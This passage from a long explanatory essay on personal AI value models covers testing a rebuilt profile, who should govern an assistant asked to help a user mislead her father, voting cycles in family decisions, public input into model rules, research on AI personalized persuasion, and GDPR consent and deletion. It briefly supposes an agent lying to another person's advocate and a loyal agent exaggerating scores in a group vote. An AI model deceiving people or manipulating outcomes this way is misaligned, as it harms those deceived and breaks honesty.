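With the old profile, the share kept is (42 − 33)/(45 − 33), or 75%. Rebuilding the profile raises it to 108%. The new assistant then gets 7 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 6 wrong that the old one got right, for a net gain of one. She should review those 13 questions before she trusts the new assistant with a contract.

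She answers the 13 questions again. On the 6 apparent losses, she repeats her earlier answer 4 times and changes it twice. On the 7 apparent gains, she repeats it 6 times and changes it once. Counting her latest answers, the new assistant is right on 8 of the 13 and the old one on 5, which brings the totals to 47 and 44. On 2 of the apparent losses, then, her view had changed or had never been firm. The other 4 are real, and she can look for what they have in common. If they all concern her father's health, the rebuilt profile is probably missing something.

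Asking her only about cases where the two assistants disagree saves her time without affecting the comparison, because where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. But it won't reveal mistakes they share. Adding a few cases where they agree would show whether both have missed a change in her values.

Sixty questions are enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a moderate loss. Suppose a move to a new model or training method turns 15% of the predictions from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by ten points. Detecting a fall that large four times out of five would take about 155 questions. Few people would answer that many in one sitting, but an assistant can collect the answers over months by occasionally asking the person what she would do before it makes a suggestion.

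The new assistant might match 50 of the 60 answers and still book a meeting over a hospital appointment. The most important limits therefore need their own test, with several differently worded situations for each, and an agent shouldn't start acting for her until it handles every one correctly. For advice, which she reads before anything happens, she could accept a lower standard and correct errors as she finds them.

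Her new answers go into the log with their dates. Any question used to improve the profile has to come out of the test set, since the assistant may now get it right only because the profile contains the answer. A new question should replace it before the next model arrives.

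## Who has authority over a value model and what limits it

An accurate value model doesn't settle what an assistant should do with it. Suppose the woman takes the job, and her profile contains a line she wrote and stands by: "I would rather my father were calm than fully informed." She asks her assistant to write to him that the company will send her home after a year, although the post is permanent. Better elicitation wouldn't change the request, because she has thought about it and her view is stable. She might also ask the assistant to do something worse, such as tell him that a document authorises a home carer when it transfers his house to her.

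### Three answers to the same lie

Branwen would let her values decide. He writes in *Guardian Angels* that the principal's ethics are not the developer's problem, and none of his three core principles protects anyone except the principal. Her twin should therefore write the letter if she would have written it. He accepts that company constitutions and terms of service may be appropriate, particularly for widely deployed superintelligent systems, but he wants no such rules inside a personal one, where they would put pressure on her own thinking. This is a strong argument for leaving her notes and drafts alone, but a weaker one for the letter, because sending it affects her father, who never agreed to live by her values.

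Seb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) places authority over personal AI advocates in nested layers. The law is the outermost layer, the provider's terms come next, and the user's wishes are at the core. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many conflicts by private deals if bargaining took little time and money. Krier thinks AI advocates could make that possible. An advocate may not help with fraud, so it would refuse to help her take the house. The letter is probably lawful, so whether the advocate may help with it depends on the provider's terms. If those forbid it, she can move to a competitor.

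Krier expects this competition to make agents loyal, but hers would be loyal to her as the customer, not to her father. He would be safer with his own advocate that asked to see her contract. Even then, her advocate might lie to his. Krier says he doesn't fully address some technical questions, including how to ensure that agents aren't deceptive.

Developers of general assistants give priority to limits that apply to everyone. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which introduces a document on how the company wants its models to behave, promises more customisation within guardrails against real harm. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary, OpenAI's rules override those of developers who build products on the model, and developers' rules override users'. OpenAI's rules include obeying the law and not facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views.

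The assistant would refuse to help with the house under these rules too. For the letter, a developer has to decide whether honesty covers only what the assistant asserts or also what it drafts for someone else to sign. An agent that writes to her father in its own name would be lying under either rule.

A ban on helping with any lie would also do harm. If another user's violent brother wanted to know where she lived, most people would want the assistant to help her mislead him. A sensible limit depends on how the lie affects the person deceived, and an assistant can judge that only if it knows something about the family.

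A milder option is to make the user stop and think. Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* proposes systems that flag when people may be about to do something they could seriously regret, and help them work out what they endorse. The assistant could ask the woman what she will tell her father when the year is over. This might save her from a mistake, but it doesn't protect her father if she has already thought about this and still wants to send the letter.

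Users also have reason to distrust limits set by companies. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may serve alongside its user's. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) predicts that agents controlled by dominant companies will deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. It argues that users should control their own agents, supported by open standards and public access to computing power and capable models.

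Publishing the limits helps with this problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a public reference point that people can critique. If a published rule stopped the letter, the woman could challenge the rule, but she couldn't do that if her assistant nudged her towards the job because her new employer advertised on the platform.

The three positions conflict less if one set of rules covers what the profile says and another covers what the system does. The woman should control what her profile says about her, because a developer who changed the line about her father to "I value honesty" would make the profile false. Limits should apply to what the system does to other people, and a separate checking agent can enforce them without changing the profile. The remaining dispute is mostly about lawful harm, such as the letter.

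### When several people's values must produce one decision

Authority is harder to assign when a decision belongs to several people. Suppose the woman, her brother and her father agree to decide together how he will live once she leaves. Each has a perfectly accurate value model, and the models give these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Carer at home | Living with the brother | Sheltered flat |
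| Her brother | Living with the brother | Sheltered flat | Carer at home |
| Her father | Sheltered flat | Carer at home | Living with the brother |

Two of the three prefer a carer to living with the brother, two prefer living with the brother to the flat, and two prefer the flat to a carer. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else, so the order of voting decides the result. If they first vote between the carer and the brother's house, the carer wins and then loses to the flat. If they first vote between the brother's house and the flat, the brother's house wins and then loses to the carer.

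More accurate models wouldn't help, because the cycle is in the family's real preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is a general problem. With three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always give a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options without regard to the others, and preventing any one person from dictating the result.

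Asking how strongly people feel can break the cycle. Suppose they score each option from 0 to 10:

| | Carer at home | Living with the brother | Sheltered flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Her brother | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Her father | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 19 |

The flat wins, although the woman likes it least. But her agent could block it by claiming that living with the brother is worth 10 to her, which would raise that option's total to 20. A loyal agent therefore has a reason to exaggerate. Comparing the totals also makes sense only if a 10 means the same to each person. Centred value scores can't show whether it does, because they compare each of a person's values only with that person's other values.

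Krier proposes rules meant to encourage honest answers. For example, when a builder wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately states the lowest compensation they would accept, and software turns the answers into one offer. Krier argues that inflating a figure only risks losing the deal, because everyone receives the same price if it goes through. However, if the price has to satisfy everyone, the homeowner with the highest figure can still raise it by inflating theirs.

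He would use prices for matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. He accepts that wealth affects what people will pay or accept. For example, a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Someone therefore has to decide which questions go to the market, and votes on the rest can produce cycles.

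*Guardian Angels* describes a different use of value models, a hypothetical system that learns the views of every member of the US Congress and simulates a debate among them within minutes. This could reveal compromises that the members would otherwise take months to find. But if their preferences form a cycle, an accurate simulation will reproduce it, and whoever sets the agenda will have considerable power over the outcome.

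### Public input into common limits

Developers have tried to give the public some say in the limits and defaults that apply to everyone. In the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements with broad support in both of the main opinion groups, merged similar ones, and trained a model on the resulting constitution.

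About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Keeping only widely shared statements avoids voting cycles, but it leaves out the questions on which people disagree, and the model will still respond in some way when a user raises them.

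In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged examples instead of writing rules. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules.

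The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and a reasoning model each turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI then adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on generating political content. It also reports that participants favoured allowing erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences, and that OpenAI adopted neither.

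The public therefore advised OpenAI, which made the decisions. The company did not take the final proposals back to participants, and it says that changes to its highest rules are the least likely to pass. It had a reason to be cautious about political content, because participants judged individual replies and weren't asked to consider mass persuasion. That reason is stronger if tailoring makes persuasion more effective.

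### Whether personal data makes an AI more persuasive

A value model is an obvious tool for anyone who wants to influence its owner. A recruiter could use the woman's profile to present the job as a way to pay for her father's care. Such influence is deliberate, unlike the accidental influence of an adviser that learns from its own effects.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported early experiments with messages that ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more influential than untailored ones.

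The best-known result comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which people debated topics such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. In the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which had 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with human opponents who had no such data. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of tailoring arguments to the participant. Some papers, including *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), wrongly attribute it to tailoring alone.

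Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The researchers first reported this difference as significant, then found a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) estimates that tailoring raises the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the study is compatible with tailoring having no effect or more than doubling the odds.

A far larger experiment found little benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in several ways, using information such as each participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it. On a 100-point scale, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average (95% interval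 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

The content of the models' messages made more difference. Prompting the models to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the simple instruction, even though it is the technique for which a value profile would seem most useful. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

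The format could explain the difference from Matz and colleagues' result. A single short message has room for only one or two points, so their framing may matter a lot, while a conversation can include 25 factual claims. The choice of comparison group also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of experiments by other researchers in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment then included people who had received no personalised answers and found no significant difference.

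In their own experiment, with 407 participants, an assistant with no tailoring was more persuasive than any of the tailored versions. People read about a fictional city's flood barrier and decided whether to approve a budget that experts recommended. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. One version explained its points with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies, another was warm and used praise and emojis, a third did both, and a neutral version did neither. In every group, most of those who had approved the budget changed their decision, so the participants were easy to sway even without personal data.

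*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for theirs. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information than a person can type.

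On current evidence, basic personal data does little to help an AI change political opinions. We can't yet conclude the same about value models, because these experiments used demographics, hobbies or opinions on a single issue, and measured the effect of one conversation on questions mostly remote from the participant's life. An adviser that has known the woman for years and understands her guilt about her father could have more influence on her decision to leave.

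It could also harm her without persuading her of anything. Suppose her new employer would pay up to 90,000 a year and she would accept 70,000. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle at 80,000. An employer whose agent can read her value model would offer 70,000, and she would earn 10,000 a year less. Preventing this requires controlling who sees the model.

Telling a person that she is being persuaded may not be enough to protect her. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products. When people saw a "Sponsored" label and a warning, 55.5% chose a promoted product, 5.7 points fewer than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The European Union's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it may be hard to prove that a well-chosen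 argument meets those conditions.

### Consent, inspection and deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals a person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent for a specific purpose. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection also covers data from which someone could infer these opinions or beliefs.

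It is less clear whether a whole value profile counts as protected data. The woman's score for achievement probably reveals no protected belief, but a high score for tradition may suggest that she is religious, and several scores together may suggest how she votes. A careful developer would treat the whole profile as protected and ask for consent to each use, because someone who agrees to receive advice about a job hasn't agreed to let an insurer or advertiser read the profile.

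Her consent doesn't cover her father's data, and the log behind her profile may contain his diagnoses. Health data has the same special protection. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities, which probably covers notes she keeps herself, but not a company that processes them for her.

She also has the right to see her data, correct it, have it deleted in many circumstances and take it elsewhere. The last right is narrower than it sounds. Regulators' guidance says that it covers data she provided, including records of what she did, but not conclusions the company drew from them. She could therefore demand to see an inferred score for caring but might not be able to export it. How much these rights achieve also depends on the form of the value model:

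| Form | What she can inspect | Where she can take it | What deletion requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | The full text | Any assistant | Removing every copy |
| Personal weights in a reward model | Numbers that mean little to her | Systems with the same base functions | Removing the weights, and possibly retraining base functions that her choices helped to shape |
| Adapter or twin | Only its answers | Systems with the same base model | Removing it and any later model that learned from it |
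| Log of what she said and did | Every entry | Any system that can read it | Removing the entries and rebuilding everything made from them |

Deletion conflicts with the append-only log that makes value models portable. If the woman regrets a bitter message about her brother, the log will carry it into each new model. The design needs an exception that lets her remove entries and retrain the model on the rest. *Guardian Angels* notes that it is hard to make a trained model forget something, so the developer also needs a list of every adapter and profile that used the message.

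Letting people read their own value profiles is only a partial safeguard. A participant in the month-long chatbot study seemed to accept an explanation of his values that contradicted his own answers. An inspection screen should therefore show the evidence behind each statement before asking whether the person agrees with it.

Krier wants users to have complete privacy and control over what their agents learn about them. Branwen worries that American law gives weak protection to data held by a company. He prefers to keep a twin on tamper-proof servers with encrypted connections, where the user can verify what software is running. At home, he thinks, thieves or relatives could get at it.

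Strong privacy makes common limits harder to enforce. If only the woman can read her model, the developer can't search profiles for people who want to defraud their parents. It shouldn't do that anyway, since holding a value isn't an offence. A check on outgoing actions could run on the same private server and block the transfer of the house without revealing her beliefs to anyone.

### Unequal service

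Authority over a value model is less useful to people whose values the system can't express. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, the best method was much better at reflecting the priorities of people who put nature first than the priorities of people who put power first. A developer may decide that an assistant shouldn't help anyone dominate others, but the developer should publish that limit. If the difference is an accident of training, it is a defect, and users who value power deserve to know that the advice they get may follow someone else's priorities.

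Values that people can't easily describe raise a similar problem. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* discusses research in which central systems for matching people with services worked well when standard questionnaires could capture what people wanted, but failed when preferences were idiosyncratic or depended on context. The essay predicts that language models will help by turning unstructured descriptions into better matches. But they may help some people more than others. *Guardian Angels* notes that the training data contains little from most of the world's population, especially on how they talk about morality and taste.

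Price could widen the gap. A twin like the one Branwen proposes is expensive to run, although he expects costs to fall. Krier suggests vouchers or publicly funded basic agents, similar to public defenders, but a basic agent might still lose out in negotiations with a better one.

### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

To inform the argument over common limits, researchers could collect real requests that affect someone else, with permission, and have independent reviewers judge how much harm each would cause. They could then record what a system does when it follows only the user's values, when it also follows the law, and when it follows a developer's full rules. Branwen's position would be harder to defend if the full rules prevented many serious harms that the law allows, while the developers' position would be harder to defend if the rules mostly blocked harmless letters. The reviewers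 should include people in the father's position as well as the user's.

The most useful trial of persuasion would give an adviser the participant's own value profile, a stranger's profile or no profile, and keep the facts the same. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) has part of this design. Its AI recommended a ranking of companies to invest in, and for some participants it adapted the framing of stock arguments to a demographic and value profile. But with 60 people in each of its four groups, the study can reliably detect only fairly large effects. If changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 2-point effect four times out of five would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

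The trial should also last for months and concern decisions in people's own lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) moves in this direction by studying personalisation in personal advice over time. Researchers should record what participants decide and whether they still endorse it later, because people's impressions of a chatbot can be a poor guide to what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. If a person's own profile influenced their decisions no more than a stranger's did, developers could worry less about tailored persuasion and concentrate on false claims and leaks. If their own profile had much more influence, there would be a strong case for barring anyone with something to sell from reading it.

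Deletion is the easiest to test. After a company says it has deleted the woman's value model, an auditor could have the company's system predict her answers to questions she has answered privately, and compare its accuracy with that of a system that never had her data. If the company's system is more accurate by more than chance would explain, some part of the model has survived.
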